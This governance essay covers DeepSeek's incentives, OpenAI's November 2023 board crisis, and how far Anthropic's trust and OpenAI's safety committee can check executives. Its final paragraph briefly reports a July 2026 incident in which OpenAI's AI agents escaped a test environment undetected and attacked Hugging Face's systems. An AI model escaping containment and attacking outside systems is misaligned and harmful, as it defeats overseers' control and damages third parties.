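The funding is a more likely explanation. Staff had been asking what their options were worth. In April, an industry insider quoted in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors May Be to Retain Top Talent* (Liu, 2026) said DeepSeek was probably raising money to put a price on employees' options and let them cash out, but that the move came "too late". The reported lull suggests that the insider was too pessimistic.

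The funding also closed off some of employees' alternatives to staying. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that, besides the ban on poaching, Liang asked investors not to fund competing companies that his employees might start. Tencent, which had hired Wang Bingxuan months earlier, became one of those investors. Reporters may also have lost interest in departures once the funding became the bigger story.

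Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek to ByteDance shows how much money a researcher could gain by leaving. Bloomberg, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) that his pay could average 100 million yuan a year, depending on the value of his options. ByteDance also ties rewards to performance more explicitly than DeepSeek does. Value The Markets' *ByteDance's Strategic Approach to Attracting and Retaining AI Talent* describes monthly performance-based option grants for staff in the company's main AI division. Many people would accept performance metrics for that much money, though we don't know why Guo left.

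Some evidence suggests that people also stay for the work. PEdaily considers DeepSeek's turnover of core researchers fairly low, even counting the earlier departures, and for most of that time nobody could say what their options were worth. Liang told investors that employees with fewer options would stay too, because they wanted to work somewhere that could achieve AGI. Comparing how often people with small and large grants leave would help test this. If those with little money at stake turn down better-paid offers and give their freedom as the reason, they probably value it a great deal. Liang would then have a strong reason to preserve it, but we would still have to see whether he did so when he wanted something else.

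### What would show that the lack of metrics limits Liang

DeepSeek's researchers probably do have more freedom because they have no KPIs, particularly on projects that need few chips. But this doesn't limit Liang. He can leave them alone because it produces better research, keep the power to reward or refuse them, and change the arrangement when it no longer suits him. Any of the following would be evidence against this view:

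- A researcher spends her unassigned time on a project Liang openly dislikes, obtains a large amount of computing power for it, and suffers no loss of pay or options.
- Options follow a fixed formula, or a committee that Liang can't overrule decides on them, and someone he wanted to reward receives less than he proposed.
- Researchers refuse to give up their unassigned time before a release, and Liang accepts a delay he had tried to avoid.
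- Liang tries to introduce KPIs or formal reviews for researchers, and abandons the plan because they won't accept it.

DeepSeek's growth may soon provide evidence on the last of these. In June the company said it wanted to at least double every department, and in October it combined several teams into a product department. Liang can't attend everyone's meetings indefinitely, and product work is easier to measure than research. If he sets targets for product managers and leaves researchers alone, we would learn little, since Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend much the same to a boss who was free to choose. We would learn far more if he wanted targets for the researchers too and they stopped him.

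## Reconstructing a contested decision: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI had an open conflict over who was in charge in November 2023, whereas outsiders have never seen DeepSeek's researchers openly try to stop Liang from doing something. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and he had the job back within five days. Many of the people involved testified under oath at a trial in California in the spring of 2026, so we can follow this struggle more closely than most others at AI companies.

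Outsiders can't tell who is in charge while a board and its chief executive agree, but a contested decision can show them. Robert Dahl built a method on this idea. He argued in 1958 that to test whether a group rules, researchers need a fair sample of important decisions on which it disagreed with other groups, and evidence that it regularly got its way. In his study of New Haven, which Bachrach and Baratz criticized, he went through decisions one by one and recorded who proposed the option that won, who blocked someone else's proposal, and who proposed something that failed.

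One crisis is not a fair sample. It can show who prevailed over Altman's job, but not who usually runs OpenAI. For a single decision, the work has four steps:

1. Establish what each party wanted beforehand, preferably from documents written before anyone knew the result.
2. Date each move, because nothing can cause an event that came before it.
3. List who could have stopped each move, and how.
4. Compare sources from the time with later testimony, and look for reasons why they differ.

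### What each party wanted beforehand

When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it called the nonprofit's board the "overall governing body" for everything the company did. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the board's six seats. The other four members were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors who owned no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

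OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six directors, so removing Altman required four votes. Exactly four directors voted to remove him, and he would have kept his seat if any one of them had refused. As a nonprofit, OpenAI also had no shareholders who could vote its directors out.

The best evidence of what Sutskever wanted is a 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors before Altman's dismissal. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that, when questioned about the memo under oath in October 2025, he said he had thought Altman should lose his job. He had considered this for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman,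 and then several directors left for various reasons.

Sutskever kept quiet because he expected to lose, so anyone who looked only at OpenAI's open disputes in early 2023 would have missed his opposition. Even in the autumn he did not show Altman the memo, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

Toner and McCauley wanted a chief executive who kept them informed. Both testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Toner testified that she was "used to" the board not being informed (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley believed that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders told the board what was going on, and she had come to doubt what Altman told her.

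Altman's account partly supports the directors' account. He described ChatGPT as a research preview built on existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. We can therefore be fairly confident that the board had no proper notice, though the two sides disagree about how much that mattered.

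Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever most or all of the screenshots in his memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her. Yet she said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. These positions are compatible, since an employee may want the board to restrain her boss but not dismiss him. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but couldn't definitely remember. If he didn't, she may not have known what her screenshots were for.

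Microsoft mainly wanted OpenAI to keep operating. It had invested $13 billion, and GeekWire reports that a memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it had taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI. We know least about what OpenAI's ordinary employees wanted, because the main evidence is a letter they signed three days after the dismissal.

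### Five days, move by move

Most of the sequence below comes from court filings that GeekWire examined. Elon Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, so messages that helped the other side may be missing.

| When | Move | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November, evening | The four directors tell Murati of their decision | Any of the four, or perhaps Murati by warning Altman |
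| Friday, noon | They dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board | Any of the four |
| Friday, by night | Brockman and several researchers resign | Only those who resigned |
| Saturday | Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff | Microsoft |
| Saturday or Sunday | The directors discuss a merger with Anthropic | The directors, Anthropic and possibly Microsoft |
| Sunday night | The board makes Emmett Shear interim chief executive, and Microsoft offers Altman a job | The board and Microsoft, each for its own move |
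| Monday | Nearly all OpenAI employees threaten to leave | The employees |
| Tuesday night | OpenAI announces Altman's return under a new board | The directors or Altman |

Microsoft can't have approved the dismissal, because Murati told Nadella about it only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The staff revolt began before Microsoft's job offer. Senior people had resigned by Friday night, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

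The merger talks show that the directors were considering more than one option. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of merging with Anthropic and that he himself was very unhappy about the idea. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Microsoft might have been another obstacle, because its 2019 agreement with OpenAI's for-profit arm gave it an effective veto over mergers.

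By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever's change of sides was not enough to bring Altman back, because the other three directors still had a majority of the four-person board.

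### What each side won and lost

Dahl's way of counting successes and defeats gives a more mixed picture than the headline that Altman won.

| Proposal | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Altman | Four directors | Reversed within five days |
| Bring Altman back as chief executive | Altman, most staff and many investors | Adopted |
| Replace the whole board | The staff who signed the letter | D'Angelo stayed, and the other three left |
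| Investigate the dismissal | Shear, among others | Adopted, under two new directors |
| Keep Diane Greene and Bing Gordon off the new board | Microsoft | Neither joined |
| Keep Larry Summers off the new board | Microsoft's president, Brad Smith | Summers joined |

When Altman returned, neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. They joined D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. These concessions suggest that the old directors still had something Altman needed, though he was off the board only until March 2024.

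### Early accounts and later testimony

Some statements from the time are good evidence of what people expected, even when those expectations proved wrong. When the directors announced the dismissal, they said they anticipated a "seamless transition" under Murati and that Brockman would stay in his job. Brockman quit within hours, and the directors replaced Murati within two days. Sutskever later testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

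The directors also said they had acted after a "deliberative review process", but Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described in his memo, because it hadn't occurred to him, and he said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever's own public statement from that week is misleading in a different way, because taken alone it suggests he had changed his mind about Altman. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported on the Monday that he "deeply regrets" his role. He testified in 2026 that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He had most likely changed his mind about the consequences of dismissing Altman, and perhaps not about Altman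 himself. He still owned a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, so he had little to gain from confirming what he had written in the memo.

Nadella had more reason to adjust his account. In November 2023 he complained that "surprises are bad" and signaled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). By 2026 Microsoft was a defendant, and he testified that Altman had started the conversations about new directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The text messages from the time are better evidence than either statement, because he did not write them for the public or a jury.

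### What the law firm and the jury decided

In December 2023 OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

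Neither finding settles whether the dismissal was wise, since a board may have good reasons to replace a chief executive even when it doesn't have to. The review also had limited independence, because Taylor and Summers, who chose the firm and oversaw its work, had both joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The findings that favor the old directors are more credible because the people who published them had reason to prefer the opposite conclusions.

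The summary also states that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Yet in his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about an internal safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. He later admitted that he knew of this only secondhand. The two documents can both be right if the directors worried more about Altman's honesty than about the model.

The trial did not settle these questions either. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit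 Over For-Profit Restructuring*, whether Microsoft had helped them do so. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Nobody asked the court to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman or who brought him back. The trial's testimony and documents are valuable here, but we can't tell from the verdict which witnesses to believe.

### Was the board's power empty?

The board had real power over Altman, even though its decision was reversed. The directors removed him, and for four days nobody could undo it. They appointed two interim chief executives. On Sunday they refused to reinstate Altman while he was at OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and on Monday they still refused, although 97% of the staff opposed them. The staff had to demand that the directors resign because nobody had the votes to remove them.

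Altman's return also looked much less certain at the time than it does now. On Monday some investors were exploring legal action, and the remaining directors were willing to test whether employees would really quit. Nadella said in interviews that he didn't know who would be chief executive the next morning. On Tuesday Altman told Microsoft he had "a positive update, ish". If the board had held no real power, we would expect its decision to have collapsed on the first day.

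The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman and choose a new chief executive on their own. But they needed other people's cooperation to keep the company running without him, because they couldn't make researchers work for his replacement.

The directors might have won more of that cooperation if they had used their power better, including by explaining their decision more fully. In the letter, which InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes, staff complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Murati also asked for a fuller justification. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and testified that he never got a specific explanation.

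The directors had good reason for some of their secrecy, because they had no votes to spare and Altman could have lobbied them if he had learned of their plans. Interviewing more witnesses or consulting Microsoft would have given them better evidence and more allies, but also made a leak more likely. A board that took those steps might have lost its majority before voting, and outsiders might never have learned of the attempt.

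But secrecy doesn't excuse the lack of an explanation after the announcement. The directors could have written down their reasons in advance and given them to the staff at noon on Friday. Their failure to do so is probably the best evidence that they handled the dismissal badly. We can't tell whether an explanation would have saved their decision, because much of their evidence came from Murati, who didn't want Altman to go.

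### Loyalty, money or fear of collapse

The number of signatures shows that the staff's threat was serious, but not why they made it. Employees who admired Altman would have signed the letter, but so would those who worried about their shares or thought the company was about to collapse.

The Information reported at the time that Altman's dismissal had put at risk a share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale went ahead after he returned. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team, including matching pay and unvested equity, would cost about $25 billion, or about $32 million each if spread evenly over 770 people. Few people would ignore that much money, but it doesn't follow that the employees who signed did so because of it.

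Employees could have signed the same letter out of fear that OpenAI would collapse, even if none of them had cared about Altman. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee assigns staying a value of 100 if OpenAI survives without Altman and 20 if it falls apart. If p is the probability that it survives, staying is worth 100p + 20(1 − p).

| Her best alternative | Value of leaving | She stays if p is above |
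|---|---|---|
| Look for a job on her own | 50 | 37.5% |
| Join her colleagues at Microsoft | 70 | 62.5% |

If this employee thinks OpenAI has a 50% chance of surviving, she stays when leaving would mean looking for a job on her own. She leaves if Microsoft offers her one. Her estimate of OpenAI's chances also depends on how many colleagues she expects to stay. Each new signature on the letter makes collapse look more likely, which gives the next person more reason to sign. Granovetter's threshold model can explain why almost everyone ends up signing, as well as why nobody objects at a meeting.

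The signers who later testified support this explanation. Murati said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Like Sutskever, both signers wanted to save the company, and at least two of the three distrusted Altman.

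But three witnesses are not a representative sample of 747 signatories, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to seek out Altman's admirers. Some people may also have signed under pressure. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman, and colleagues pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. Fear of collapse was probably the most widely shared motive, but the evidence doesn't show how many people would have signed for that reason alone. It would help to know who signed first and how much unvested equity they had.

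We also don't know how many employees would have carried out the threat, because the directors gave way first. Altman told staff afterward that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

### How much Microsoft decided

Microsoft's influence is clearest in the text messages from Tuesday 21 November. Altman asked whether Microsoft's executives could accept particular people as directors, and Nadella and Scott ruled some of them out. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Scott used that phrase about Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March.

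But Microsoft also lost an argument over Summers. Smith called him "too risky", and Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company. Nadella then asked for Summers's phone number. If Microsoft had controlled the new board, Smith's objection should have counted for more. We also can't tell whether Greene or Gordon would have joined without the objections, since the executives discussed more than a dozen names.

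The job offer probably mattered more than the texts. Microsoft (2023) announced on Sunday that it would hire Altman, Brockman and "colleagues", and the staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. This gave 770 people somewhere to go together. Other companies were also trying to recruit them, so many could have left anyway, but they would have had to split up among them.

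Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than seeing them join competitors. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as testifying that "we wanted to hang on to the band". People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* reports that he also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. His denial is plausible because Microsoft didn't need to make that demand. Microsoft would have Altman's team whether or not he returned to OpenAI, while the directors stood to lose nearly all of OpenAI's staff.

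Microsoft most likely strengthened the staff's threat but did not make the decision itself. A message from Microsoft threatening to withhold money or computing power unless the board reinstated Altman would be strong evidence that it did more.

It is less clear why the three remaining directors gave way on Tuesday after refusing on Monday. They may have concluded that the staff would carry out their threat to leave. They may also have got better terms, since D'Angelo kept his board seat, while Altman lost his and agreed to an investigation. Toner had reportedly told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. If all three had been willing to accept that outcome, the threat would not have changed their decision.

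### Information, money and the threat to leave

The board had the right to dismiss Altman long before it had the information to do so, much like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. The directors learned about the company mainly through Altman until two of his senior colleagues went to the board directly, and then they acted quickly. But their new information came from very few people, and they shared little of it with the staff whose cooperation they needed. OpenAI later set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could give a future board another source of information.

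Money helped the side without board votes. The independent directors had no equity, so they could act without risking their own wealth, but they had little to offer employees who were worried about losing money. Microsoft could offer those employees jobs and was prepared to spend billions of dollars on them. To predict on Friday how the dispute would end, an outsider would have needed to know who sat on the board, that a share sale was pending, and who could afford to hire the whole staff.

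Employees' threat to leave restored OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 because nearly all of them made it at once and had somewhere to go. Later departures by the company's safety researchers had much less effect. When OpenAI broke up Campbell's small team at the end of 2024, about half its members left rather than take other jobs there, but the decision stood.

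## Checking whether an oversight body can stop the executives

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they knew little about what the company was doing and couldn't keep its staff without him. So when a company says that an independent body oversees its executives, its legal powers are only the first thing to check. Six questions cover most of what matters:

1. What may the body decide?
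2. What does it learn, and how early?
3. Who chooses its members?
4. What do the members stand to gain or lose?
5. Who can abolish or outvote it?
6. Has it ever said no?

A weakness in one area can cancel an oversight body's strengths in others. As an invented example, suppose executives plan a dangerous release. The oversight body has a 90% chance of having the legal right to stop it, an 80% chance of learning about the danger in time, a 70% chance of being willing to act, and an 80% chance that its decision survives. If these chances are independent, the body stops the release about 40% of the time. Perfect legal powers would raise this only to 45%, while members who were always willing to act would raise it to 58%. Companies tend to advertise an oversight body's legal powers, which may not be its weakest part.

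### What Anthropic's trust can decide

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, but it can't order anyone to cancel a release. Trustees who wanted to stop one would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This could work for a change of strategy that takes months, but it would be a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week.

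Accounts differ on whether the trust also has vetoes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) found no such vetoes in the charter, only a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions. loops adds that Anthropic has to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, cite specific clauses, so their account is probably more reliable for the charter they read, which predates the IPO. The *Journal* may have meant that the trust can block decisions through its directors.

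The charter did protect the trust against executives adding directors until the trust's choices were in the minority. According to Fried and Reiter, executives needed the trust's consent to change the size of the board unless the trust elected at least half of the new directors. Starting from four of seven seats, the trust would keep its majority however many directors joined on those terms.

Until recently, that majority of four out of seven directors (57%) could not decide some matters alone. Those matters needed the votes of 61% of the directors or the approval of a director chosen by investors. loops found that the September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, though a private agreement with investors may still give their director special powers.

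It is also unclear whether Anthropic's executives need the board's approval to release a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for the executives to defer to the board. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consisted in October of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee that has to approve each release would constrain executives much more than one that reads reports about releases afterward.

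### How quickly the trust has filled its seats

The trust was slow to use its right to choose directors. From 2023 it could elect one of the five directors, but it did not choose its first, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Time reported that month that the trust would be able to elect two directors from July and three from November. By April 2026, when the board had seven seats, Fried and Reiter counted four directors chosen by the trust. Kreps resigned the next month, and his seat was still empty in early October.

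The trustees may have wanted to fill seats promptly but struggled to find good candidates, who need to understand AI without having a stake in a competitor. Indeed, loops presumes that Kreps himself left because of a conflict of interest. But an empty seat helped the executives whatever the reason for it, because the chief executive could break ties.

Outsiders disagree about which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter's list for April includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and leaves out Liddell. The list by loops includes Liddell, whom loops inferred by elimination to be the trust's choice, and leaves out Amodei. Both lists predate the prospectus. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust had given one of its four seats to a co-founder who is also the chief executive's sister, and its majority on the board depended on her vote.

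### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to Time. The trustees have since chosen their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when Richard Fontaine joined.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Executives choose Jason Matheny, Paul Christiano, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson | 5 |
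| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for a US government job | 3 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins, and Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Judging by these announcements, the trust has not had five trustees since December 2023. Whenever it had only three, any two were a majority. The trustees are responsible for filling vacancies, so Anthropic's executives may not be to blame, but the trustees have left seats empty for years and don't seem eager to use their power.

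Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from the group that the executives chose. That only slightly weakens the worry that the trustees are the founders' friends, because that group went on to pick the others. The newer trustees are eminent people with careers of their own. Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. They probably have less to fear from annoying Anthropic than a young AI researcher would. But they may not have much time for the trust or be able to judge a model's test results. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

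Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Having no equity removes the most obvious reason to favor profit, but a trustee may still hope for a job at Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

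If trustees can move straight into senior jobs at Anthropic, each has some reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Cuéllar may still have acted with complete independence until the day he left. To judge how much the incentive mattered in his case, we would need to know when he and the company first discussed the job, and whether he took part in the trust's decisions after that. A rule barring trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave the trust would largely solve the problem.

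### Whether shareholders can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by the trust's legal advisers, explains how Anthropic can change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders can change them together. The trustees and the directors could also change them until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can change them alone, even if every trustee objects. The advisers call this a "failsafe", and the majority it requires grows over time.

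The 2024 blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* based its charge mainly on this rule. Anthropic had not said how large the majority must be, and the post argued that if it were small, investors could remove the trust as soon as it became inconvenient. The post also argued that the trust agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if nobody had intended that. After learning more about who held the shares, the critic tentatively judged the threshold reasonable, but still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement.

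The strongest version of the charge was wrong, because the trust has since elected directors. The supermajority threshold was still uncertain in late October 2026, when Bilanz reported that the trust's rules remained undisclosed. The threshold matters because a trust with a 60% supermajority would be very different from one with a 90% supermajority.

Whether the trust can be overruled also depends on whose votes count. In 2024 Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so could not help to overrule the trust. Since the IPO, the founders have had just over half of the general vote. If the trust agreement counts those votes, no supermajority can overrule the trust without the founders. This protects the trust from outside investors, but it also lets the people the trust is supposed to check decide whether an attempt to overrule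 it succeeds. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Israel also told Time that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, worried investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, because even the directors whom the trust elects owe duties to stockholders. This is a weak legal argument, because the law gives directors of a public benefit corporation a lot of room to sacrifice profit, and a board majority can dismiss a chief executive. But he may still be right about how those directors would behave. In July 2026, Anthropic described the trust to the public as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but an investor who heard the first would think the trust weaker than a citizen who read the second.

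### Whether the trust has said no

There is no well-known case of the trust stopping something Anthropic's executives wanted. As with any oversight body that has never openly objected, we can learn little from this about whether it could. Looking at a decision on which the two sides could plausibly have disagreed would be more useful.

The best case to check is Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, in February 2026. The company's earlier policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. The trust had three members at the time, one of whom had joined the previous month. If they objected and the board went ahead, their advice wasn't binding, and if they agreed, the trust didn't constrain the executives on that occasion. Good evidence of a constraint would be that an early draft weakened the policy further and the executives backed down because the trustees threatened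 to replace directors. A researcher could start by comparing the first draft the trustees saw with the final version.

Fried and Reiter note that the trust has the same three purposes as the company, which include stockholders' financial interests. The trustees may therefore approve a risky but profitable decision without neglecting their duty. If they never say no, they may have weighed the same considerations as the executives and agreed with them.

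### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they used this to obtain concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, counts 20. The one it considers most important requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' earnings, when they decide about safety and security, which Anthropic's directors are not required to do.

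The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Fried and Reiter quote the clause that lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model meets the company's risk thresholds. The attorneys general also defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee does, so executives would find it hard to argue that a halt was outside its remit. Formally, this power is much more direct than any held by Anthropic's trust.

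The company's charter also largely determines how much control the Foundation has over the board. Fried and Reiter report that only the Foundation can appoint directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, but the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements, so shareholders have little reason to do so.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and make the nonprofit an important shareholder instead. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general, though it did get rid of the cap on investors' profits. The failed attempt to end the nonprofit's control is some of the best evidence in this field that a constraint was real, but Fried and Reiter's account credits the attorneys general and civic leaders, not the nonprofit's own directors.

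### One group of people on two boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the board of the company it controls. Altman is one of the nine, so he belongs to both the company's management and the Foundation board that oversees it.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to find at least two directors who would not serve on the company's board, including the safety committee's chair. Zico Kolter, the chair, was the first. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, became the second on 9 September 2026, less than two months before the deadline. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

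*OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum. Two directors can't win a vote on a board of 11, because any majority of six needs at least four people who also sit on the company's board. Still, Christiano could make a difference if he learns things at the company's meetings that the Foundation would otherwise miss, or if his resignation would embarrass OpenAI. He was appointed soon after a serious safety incident, so OpenAI may have wanted his reputation more than his vote, but what he does when he disagrees matters more than why he was appointed.

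Overlapping boards probably keep the Foundation better informed. OpenAI's old directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, and people who sit on the company's board are less likely to be surprised in this way. But the overlap probably also makes the Foundation less willing to act. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

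Some directors also have money at stake in OpenAI's business partners. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Halting a release could reduce OpenAI's need for chips, so a director with chip shares could lose money by supporting a halt. These ties don't show that any director voted for his own benefit. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and the company's board itself judges who qualifies.

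The Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, so it also benefits when the company makes money. Its directors decide which causes receive the proceeds. Fried and Reiter think this will make the directors somewhat less willing to give up profit, even if they keep none of the money themselves.

### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, management first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee can step in, but if it does nothing, that decision stands.

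This default favors release, since a late report doesn't stop a launch under OpenAI's arrangement. If the committee had to approve every model in writing, a late report or a missed meeting would delay the launch. The committee's members have other jobs, and *OpenAI Report Card* relays Not For Private Gain's doubts that a handful of part-time directors can realistically do this work. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more hopeful and told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

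The committee has not halted or delayed a release in any well-known case, though it could have done so without telling anyone. The best-known delay at OpenAI came from Altman, who in July 2025 postponed a model with downloadable weights, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. This shows that the chief executive will sometimes choose a delay, as Anthropic's did with its training run, but not that anyone else can impose one.

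OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 might have tested the committee. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with the release. The law requires companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the Midas Project replied that if the plan was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. If the accusation was right, the committee either missed the problem or let it pass. Internal records could show which happened. The first thing to check is whether anyone asked the committee to interpret the plan.

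The most serious known incident happened before any release, in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the escape as undetected and says that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly beforehand. Stopping a launch can't prevent harm that occurs during training or testing. But the agreement lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models, so the committee could have demanded changes afterward. Whether it did is probably the most revealing question about its record so far.

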